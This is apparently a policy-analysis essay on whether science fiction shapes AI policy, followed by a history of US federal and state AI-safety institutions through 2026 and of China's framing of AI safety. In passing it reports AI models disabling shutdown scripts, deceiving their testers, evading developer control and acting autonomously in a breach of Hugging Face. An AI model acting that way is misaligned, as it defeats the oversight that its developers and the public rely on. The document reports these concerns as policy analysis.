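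The survey's 467 participants came from seven countries, about half of them recruited from universities and half from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The sample was not representative, so the ranking is rough. But if Japanese people were as fond of robots as is often supposed, one would expect some sign of it even in this sample.

Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009), in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, compared staff at one American and one Japanese university. Besides asking for opinions, they used implicit tests, which time how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories share a key. Someone who sorts faster when weapons share a key with robots than with humans presumably links weapons more strongly with robots. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans and weapons more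 with robots. The researchers concluded that something other than attitude probably explains why Japan adopted so many robots, and suggested factors such as history, religion, economic structure and government policy.

University staff are not the general public either, and implicit tests predict behaviour only weakly. Both studies are also about physical robots in the 2000s, and a person who likes a robot dog may still worry about software that writes its own code. Still, the studies undercut the claim that Japanese people's affection for robots is an established fact that can be used to explain policy.

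Rees suspects that the belief is common partly because of what people in different cultures assume about each other. Westerners have long associated automata with the East. Around 807, the caliph of Baghdad sent Charlemagne a water clock with moving knights that astounded the court. Much later, Westerners came to picture Eastern societies as bureaucracies that crush the individual, and robots fit that picture too. Japan's own government has also promoted the belief through official scenarios of families living with robots. Yet it was a Japanese roboticist, Masahiro Mori, who in 1970 described the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a machine looks almost human.

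### Does fiction reach governments?

A single film could affect a policy decision even if stories do not divide neatly by country. Carpenter notes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely study it with observational data. The cases below are among the best documented. A story counts here as a cause if the government would probably have acted differently, or much later, without it, and as rhetoric if officials used it to explain or embellish a decision they had other reasons to make. States can also influence fiction.

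**WarGames and computer security.** On June 4, 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into the main computer of North American air defence and nearly starts a world war, thinking he is playing a game. Four days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, Reagan retold the plot and asked the country's top military officer, General John Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. Working groups and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

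Fiction rarely comes closer to causing a policy than this, but the film mostly affected the timing. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone who broke into one part of a shared network could roam through the rest. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a directive in which the Ford administration had already told the National Security Agency to help protect private networks against Soviet eavesdropping. Vessey could answer within a week because he asked a Pentagon official who had once worked at that agency. In the summer of 1983, a group of Milwaukee teenagers also made national news by breaking into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

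Ware had also advised the screenwriters. When they doubted that an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone, he told them that officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. So a president learned of an expert's worry through a film and then asked the experts about it.

*WarGames* had little influence over what happened next. NSDD-145 put the National Security Agency in charge of securing the country's computers. Civil liberties advocates in Congress objected to giving a spy agency that role, and the issue disappeared from high-level politics for a dozen years. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) describes a longer legacy for the film, because members of Congress watched clips of it during hearings on the anti-hacking law that grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

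*WarGames* is also a film about AI. Its military computer cannot tell a game from a war, and it keeps trying to launch missiles after the boy has stopped playing. Yet the directive addressed only intruders and eavesdroppers. The government already had experts on break-ins and an agency that wanted the work, but it had no comparable office for machines that do not stop when told to. The film could have supported either concern, so the existing institutions probably explain the choice better.

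New America also credits science fiction writers with influencing Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a council of authors and aerospace experts, and Reagan used language from its reports in his 1983 speech announcing the plan. But these writers influenced Reagan by sending him proposals, as other lobbyists do. Other science fiction writers, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, criticized the plan as technically impossible.

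President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* that at Camp David he had watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that "if he hadn't already been concerned", the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the rogue AI had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

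Reed had claimed much less than that. The same interview mentions fake images of Biden and his dog, and software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden's cabinet and science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, before the film opened, Biden had told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. The order's rules on labelling AI-generated content are much closer to Biden's concern about fakes than to the film's story of a sunken submarine.

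The film could still have had some effect on the parts of the order about advanced models. To show this, someone would have to find a draft that changed after that weekend at Camp David. Without such evidence, the story is best treated as an aide's colourful way of explaining a concern the president already had.

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to propose a law on robots. It begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. It later cites Asimov's laws, which in his stories forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

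Most of the text that follows is about ordinary legal problems, such as who pays when a robot causes damage and whether existing product liability rules cover a machine that learns. Parliament even turned Asimov's laws into something like a manufacturer's duty, saying that the laws must apply to designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert them into machine code.

An earlier European Parliament draft already opened with Frankenstein. It also warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and might then endanger humanity's control over its creation, and perhaps humanity's survival. The adopted resolution says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. It insists on human control over intelligent machines "at all times" but doesn't mention the survival of the species. Members kept the Frankenstein reference when they removed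 the existential risk, which suggests that the reference was largely decorative.

Fiction may have had more influence on the proposal to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, and complained that it rested on a picture of robots distorted by science fiction. Even if they were right, the Commission never created the legal status, or the European robotics agency that Parliament had also asked it to consider.

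**China's guidance on science fiction films.** In August 2020 the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued ten measures to promote science fiction films. They included support for scripts and better special effects, and China Daily's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films* (2020) also reports favourable finance and taxation. The Film Administration belongs to the Communist Party's Central Publicity Department, and RADII's *Chinese Film Authorities Put Sci-Fi at Heart of “Movie Superpower” Plan* quotes an instruction in the guidance that film-makers "highlight Chinese values".

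In China, the state is steering fiction through ten measures to support science fiction films. The measures set up a pool of science advisers for film-makers and recommend good science fiction films to schoolchildren. In *国家助力发展的十条政策来了*, a commentary for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Zhang, a senior figure in China's film critics' association, connects the measures to the national strategy of becoming a scientific power. He sees them as a long-term way to train scientific talent, and adds that the trade war with the United States has made innovation more urgent. He praises *The Wandering Earth* for putting China at the centre of saving the planet and for its collectivist spirit.

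A generation earlier, officials had treated science fiction very differently. Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China’s AI Ambition* recounts that researchers founded the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1981 partly to separate AI from pseudoscience and science fiction. Two years later, critics attacked science fiction during a campaign against "spiritual pollution". The vision of a technologically strong China existed in both periods, so it alone did not determine how the state treated these stories.

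It is hard to tell how well the steering works. Shen (2020) reported that some experts doubted whether state initiatives could produce better science fiction. The industry has grown. Chen and Yao (2026), in *《2026 中国科幻产业报告》解读*, put its 2025 revenue at 126.1 billion yuan, up 15.7 percent in a year. But this figure includes games, merchandise and tourism, and the film boom began before the guidance. Zhang counted some 280 science fiction projects that film-makers registered for cinemas and online release in 2019.

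Official support did not stop film-makers from portraying AI as dangerous. *The Wandering Earth II* (2023) celebrates Chinese engineering, but it also reveals that the computer from the first film helped cause several of humanity's disasters. Chinese films made since 2020 are therefore weak evidence of what the public independently believes, but they do suggest that the Chinese state sees no great harm in stories about loss of control.

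American officials also use fiction. According to New America, the Marines use it to imagine future wars, and the Army Cyber Institute models threats in graphic novels. But these projects are mainly for training and planning, and are much smaller than an attempt to promote a whole genre to the public.

### Do films change public opinion?

Fiction could also affect policy by changing what voters want. The most direct test concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that came from films. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, partly shares this suspicion. He writes that he is "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate, and wonders whether people would fear these weapons if the films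 didn't exist (quoted in ICDS, 2018).

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in a 2018 study, which they summarize for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the term "killer robots" affected respondents' views.

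Neither the term "killer robots" nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. In an earlier discussion of the campaign, Carpenter argued that activists were channelling a fear that people already had, although the "killer robots" label seemed to affect media coverage.

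The finding about fans is harder to interpret than the finding about reminders. Young and Carpenter could randomize who answered the film questions first, but not who had spent years watching science fiction. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films that match their views. Later surveys that also link science fiction viewing to attitudes towards AI have the same problem.

Some experiments assign people a story, so that their existing views don't determine what they watch or read. In one, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer idea of what such robots are than people who watched a different film. This clearer idea was associated with a stronger sense of connection between robots and themselves, so a robot film need not make its audience more afraid. Three other experiments found that dystopian fiction made people readier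 to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. None of these experiments shows that a film can create support for an AI safety law, because they studied attitudes to robots and politics in general.

Another problem with testing *The Terminator* on Americans is that almost all of them already know the story. A reminder adds very little to decades of exposure, so the lack of an effect doesn't show what Americans would think if nobody had made the film. Comparing them with people in countries that Hollywood never reached would help, but there are few such countries.

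The average citizen may also be the wrong person to study. A few hundred officials, researchers and company founders have a large say in which AI dangers get attention, and technical people probably watch more science fiction than most. If stories mainly affect devoted fans, as Young and Carpenter's results suggest, those stories could have a large influence in an AI laboratory or a ministry but barely change the results of a national poll. Testing this would require a sample of the people who write AI policy.

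## Whose safety concerns became institutions in the United States?

Presidents of both parties have said that the United States must lead the world in AI. Since 2023, their administrations have founded a federal office for AI safety, renamed it, narrowed its role, and put an intelligence agency in charge of testing how well advanced models can hack. This history is a useful test of the theory because the goal of leading hardly changed, while the party in power changed once and the models improved greatly.

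### Leadership as a race

In February 2019 President Trump signed the executive order that launched the American AI Initiative. He declared American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to the country's economy and security. The order directed agencies to fund research, share government data, train workers, help write technical standards, and keep critical AI technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It also included civil liberties and privacy, but largely as conditions for the public trust needed to get the most out of AI.

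By July 2025, the US government had come to describe AI leadership as a race to be won. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the administration's new strategy as a bid for supremacy over China, with dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. The White House compared this to winning the space race, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025). Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, a White House adviser, as the main staff drafter. The Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with politicians, hosted the launch with the *All-In* podcast. One of the podcast's hosts, the investor David Sacks, was then Trump's chief adviser on AI.

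Most of the plan's 90-odd actions are about building faster, but several address risks. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for research on interpreting and controlling frontier systems, on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence. It also calls for federal testers to assess whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. A vision of AI as a race evidently leaves room for safety work, at least when that work can be presented as a way to win.

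### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden also wanted to win, and in his executive order of October 2023 he promised that responsible innovation would "allow the United States to lead in AI". Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary, argued that safety builds trust, which speeds adoption. Biden's officials and Trump's therefore shared much of the same goal but drew nearly opposite conclusions about how much oversight it required.

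Biden's order covered a wide range of dangers. Companies had to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order was aimed at models that might seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, or "the evasion of human control or oversight", which is effectively loss of control. Other parts told agencies to prevent discrimination by software in housing, criminal justice and public benefits.

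Different people had pressed for each part. Civil rights groups and researchers had worked on biased algorithms for years, and in 2022 Alondra Nelson, a sociologist then at the White House science office, led the writing of a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vice President Kamala Harris tried to unite the two camps in a speech in London two days after Biden signed the order. She asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan.

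On the same trip, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards and mostly cannot enforce them. Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. He had led work at OpenAI on alignment, making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and was among the best-known researchers worried about AI takeover. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

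Congress gave the institute up to $10 million that year but never passed a law to establish it, so a later commerce secretary could change it at will. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden made the institute the companies' main contact for testing, but told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

### From safety to "demonstrable risks"

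Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this, saying the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Three days later he signed his own order, committing the government to global AI dominance and to systems free from ideological bias.

In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, it may want rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so officials should ask who benefits. In a less noticed line, he also said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window".

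In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". It stayed within NIST and continued to work with companies. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resist foreign regulation of American companies.

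The testing continued as Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their agreements to match the new priorities, and more large companies signed up in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release and published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This interest in foreign models was new. Biden's order dealt with foreigners who rent American computing power, but it assigned no one to inspect Chinese models that Americans might use.

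### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. Cybersecurity Dive dates the change to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find software flaws, and reports that officials were considering mandatory reviews of all new models.

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had already left his post, raised concerns. He signed an order in private on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical. These conflicting accounts make it hard to judge how much effect Sacks's objection had.

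The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by crediting American leadership to talent and to the refusal to burden companies with regulation. It then sets up a testing program in four stages:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a score, and here the tasks would measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
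2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.
3. A company that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The clock therefore runs out when the first outside organizations receive the model, which may be well before the public does.
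4. The company and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of letting operators of critical infrastructure fix their systems early.

Another clause rules out using this program to create any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Trump would probably have needed a new law to require licences anyway, but the clause also directs officials not to work towards such a requirement.

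A published test of hacking skill could help attackers, and companies could train their models to do well on it, but outsiders cannot check the results of a secret test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and recommends independent assessment by research centres that already do classified work for the military. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, points out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label or see the test behind it (Breaking Defense, 2026).

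The order deals only with cyber dangers, not with biological or chemical weapons, loss of control or discrimination. It also moves the lead from the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, to security and finance agencies. Those agencies must consult Commerce, along with other departments.

A presidential memorandum followed within days. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it called for closer partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The order and the memorandum thus treat frontier models as both possible weapons and national property.

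On June 12, ten days after ruling out licences, the administration barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it would have to switch the models off for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the episode a de facto licensing regime, improvised from export powers not designed for AI. That seems fair, although the restriction lasted less than three weeks.

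### What officials have carried out since

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

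The NSA, at least, is eager to play its role. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba described extensive talks with leading developers but did not say which companies were taking part. Outsiders can therefore tell that the program exists, but not how many models it has tested or whether a test has ever delayed a release.

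CAISI meanwhile became less visible. In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told it to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asks that the NSA and CAISI work together and that CAISI publish where possible. Budd argues only from competition, saying that open findings help American companies and that the DeepSeek evaluations steered buyers away from unsafe Chinese products. He does not mention the public's right to know what the models can do.

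In September the administration turned to voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised independent audits and internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

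The push for these commitments came after a breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A class-action suit against OpenAI over the breach depends partly on the incident's autonomous nature. The breach brought concern about systems that act outside their makers' control back to the White House, after that concern had largely disappeared from federal orders.

### Which concerns have a federal home

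| Concern | Late 2024 | Late 2026 | Prominent advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Safety institute, NSA | NSA benchmarks, CAISI, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Intelligence agencies, White House cyber officials, Anthropic |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Safety institute, screening of DNA orders | CAISI | Biosecurity researchers, AI companies |
| Foreign models and theft | Mainly export controls on chips | CAISI evaluations, warnings from the NSA and FBI | Members of Congress worried about China, AI companies |
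| Loss of control | Safety institute, the 2023 order | Research goals in the Action Plan, a voluntary commitment | Center for AI Safety, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Discrimination | The 2023 order, rules for agencies' own AI | Weaker rules for agencies' own AI | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Electronic Privacy Information Center |

Concern about theft has grown fastest. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation hurts the same companies the government wants to win the AI race, so the national and commercial interests coincide.

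Biological misuse remained a policy concern with less controversy. In May 2025, Trump told officials to revise the policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories can use to build viruses, and his administration called for stronger screening in the Action Plan. The concern seems to survive changes of government easily because it resembles older worries about weapons and no large group of voters or companies opposes acting on it.

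Concerns about discrimination lost the most institutional support. Trump's officials dropped the civil rights programme in Biden's order, and in April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a rule treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more. Most claims about biased algorithms are of this kind, since developers rarely program a system to discriminate on purpose. Federal agencies must still assess AI that makes important decisions about people, including its effects on civil rights.

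Under Trump, the term "bias" entered federal procurement rules with a different meaning. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only politically neutral language models, which in his view ruled out models built around diversity and inclusion. Both administrations thought biased AI was a public problem, but they disagreed about whom it harmed.

### California, New York and Illinois

State legislators have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of AI, but Congress has not. California was the first state to do so, after a failed attempt in 2024. That year Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom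 vetoed it.

Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's revoked order used. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

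So the US state where most of the leading AI companies are based has a law that addresses loss of control. The proposed duty to have an off switch did not become law, however, and companies are mainly required to disclose information. Bullock gives xAI as an example of how little this can require. Its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could end humanity, yet the company complies by publishing a sparse document that describes its precautions in general terms.

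New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Unlike that law, it gives the state's financial regulator some power to write further rules. Illinois then passed a law that adds audits by outside firms. Bullock doubts that the audits will work well, because the AI companies choose and pay the auditors and Illinois has few ways to police their quality.

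State lawmakers also still address more immediate harms. Duball notes that most state activity concerns chatbots and automated decisions about people. Colorado had already passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024.

### The effort to override the states

Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders tried again in November. They then left the measure out of the annual defence bill.

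*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a $150 million lobbying fight, with donors funding both sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which defends state laws, receives money from donors who worry about AI safety, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The best-funded opponent is Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

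In December 2025 Trump tried to act without Congress by issuing an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his officials considered onerous. The order singled out Colorado's discrimination law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that federal agencies cannot do it either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the group has contested every such federal move since then.

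Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a bargain. Their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have turned CAISI into a regulator with $100 million a year, licensed auditors and the power to write rules. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk and wants federal rules, considered it the best federal proposal so far but opposed it because courts might read "specifically regulating" to cover far more than the three state safety laws.

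On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill's requirements include audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and its uniform national standards are meant to prevent conflicting state rules. By the end of September Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

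Democrats will then control both chambers. The patchwork of state laws remains in force for now, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects it to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

### Race, party or new capability?

The change of party in the White House explains what happened to concerns about AI discrimination better than competition with China does. Biden's officials also wanted the United States to lead in AI, and they thought civil rights rules would help, or at least would not hurt. Trump's retreat from disparate-impact cases extended well beyond AI, to areas where the United States was not competing with China. Someone who knew only the two parties' positions on civil rights in 2024 could have predicted most of what happened.

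Mythos is a more likely cause of the June 2026 order than the party in power, because the same president had spent more than a year dismissing such worries. The timing fits, and according to Bullock, Trahan cited the model's hacking ability as her reason for supporting a federal bill. But that ability does not explain which agency got the work. The NSA had been formally responsible for classified cyber testing since Biden's 2024 memorandum, so Mythos seems to have made an existing assignment urgent. Budd's letter is part of a long dispute over whether intelligence or standards agencies should do this work. In 1987 Congress partly undid Reagan's directive on computer security by taking civilian government systems from the NSA and giving them to the bureau that is now NIST.

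The race vision best explains how officials define a danger and what they leave alone. It fits the inspection of Chinese models, the alarm over distillation and the habit of defending safety research as useful to the military. It also fits the refusal to require licences, but so do a general faith in free markets and lobbying by companies that would have needed them. The export ban of June 12 is harder to explain, because although keeping a powerful model from foreigners fits a race, the ban also took one of the country's best models away from Americans.

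State laws are the hardest to explain by a national vision. California and Texas share the same national vision, but of the two, only California requires developers to report models that escape control. The three states with such laws all have Democratic governments, which again suggests that party explains the difference, but the Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows that many Republicans also refused to give up state power for speed.

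A forecaster in 2019 who knew only the text of the American AI Initiative could have foreseen the focus on foreign rivals, the protection of American technology and the reluctance to regulate, but would probably have missed the AI Safety Institute, the reporting duties of 2023, the export ban and the state laws. Such a forecast would have been better than chance, but it would have left out many of the institutions that deal with loss of control.

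## Whose safety concerns became institutions in China?

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, a year and a half before Trump launched the American AI Initiative. China has had the same leader and ruling party ever since, and officials still describe AI in much the same way, as a driver of national development that the state can steer. But their writing about loss of control has changed a lot. The 2017 plan barely mentions it, while in September 2026 a standards committee described models that disable their shutdown scripts. A fairly constant vision cannot explain this change by itself.

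### An engine the state can steer

The 2017 plan set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). It projected that AI would modernize factories, improve care for an ageing population and help officials maintain public order. In a short passage on risk, it called for officials to watch AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and for the state to be able to assess and control AI's safety by 2025.

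The plan predates all the AI rules described below, so it counts as evidence of the vision. A forecaster with only the plan would probably have expected agencies that promote the use of AI, rules against threats to public order, and safety work that does not slow the industry much.

In August 2025 the State Council followed up with the "AI+" initiative, which mainly aims to get people to use AI. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the targets are for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee, who works for an American think tank concerned with technological competition, thinks Chinese industrial policy puts exceptional weight on how fast people adopt AI, not just how fast companies develop it.

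The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. The preface to its 2025 report on AI safety governance describes a "development flywheel" in which innovation leads to use and use leads to more innovation. CAICT says the industry will grow well only if it builds a "safety core" into the flywheel. This view treats safety as part of what drives development, whereas the American vision of nuclear power treated it as a way to contain the reactor.

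President Xi Jinping described a similar future at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and asked how people should get along with thinking machines. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati sees a vision Chinese leaders have developed over a decade, in which people collaborate with machine intelligence provided it stays under human control. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable.

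### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security. It can describe a car that protects its passengers, a password that nobody can guess or a government that nobody can overthrow. The word appears twice on the cover of the latest national framework on AI risks. The official English version translates it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote the framework.

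Chinese officials usually pair anquan with development. Under the standard formula, the country should give equal weight to development and security and sacrifice neither. The formula doesn't specify what officials should do when a safety test would delay a product.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI that shows how broad the word can be. According to Lee, Chen listed six categories of risk, starting with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use fake recordings and automated accounts to divide the public, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of online information and more domestic technology. He did not propose slowing AI down. Lee interprets Chen as seeing security as "the political condition that allows development". The Straits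 Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chen also warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the document with the two translations on its cover, has a similar range. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its list of anquan risks includes models that deceive their testers, training data that leads a model to produce illegal information, and foreign countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. An American AI company would probably assign these problems to an alignment team, a content moderation team and a lobbyist, respectively. The entry on chips fits a development vision like South Korea's, in which dependence on foreigners is itself a danger.

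The broad meaning of "safety" can help scientists who worry about extinction, because they can add their concern to an agenda that officials already support. It can also mislead foreigners, since a ministry might announce progress in "AI safety" after improving only its censorship. "Controllable", another common word in Chinese AI policy, is similarly ambiguous. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. The requirements placed on companies, and the consequences of not meeting them, are a better guide to Chinese policy than these words.

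### The rules that companies must follow

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is also a Communist Party body. It and other agencies regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the immediate priority as "content security", which means keeping AI output from undermining the Party's control of information. The regulators softened the draft 2023 rules, and the final version gives development and security equal emphasis. Singer and colleagues link the change to the Party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

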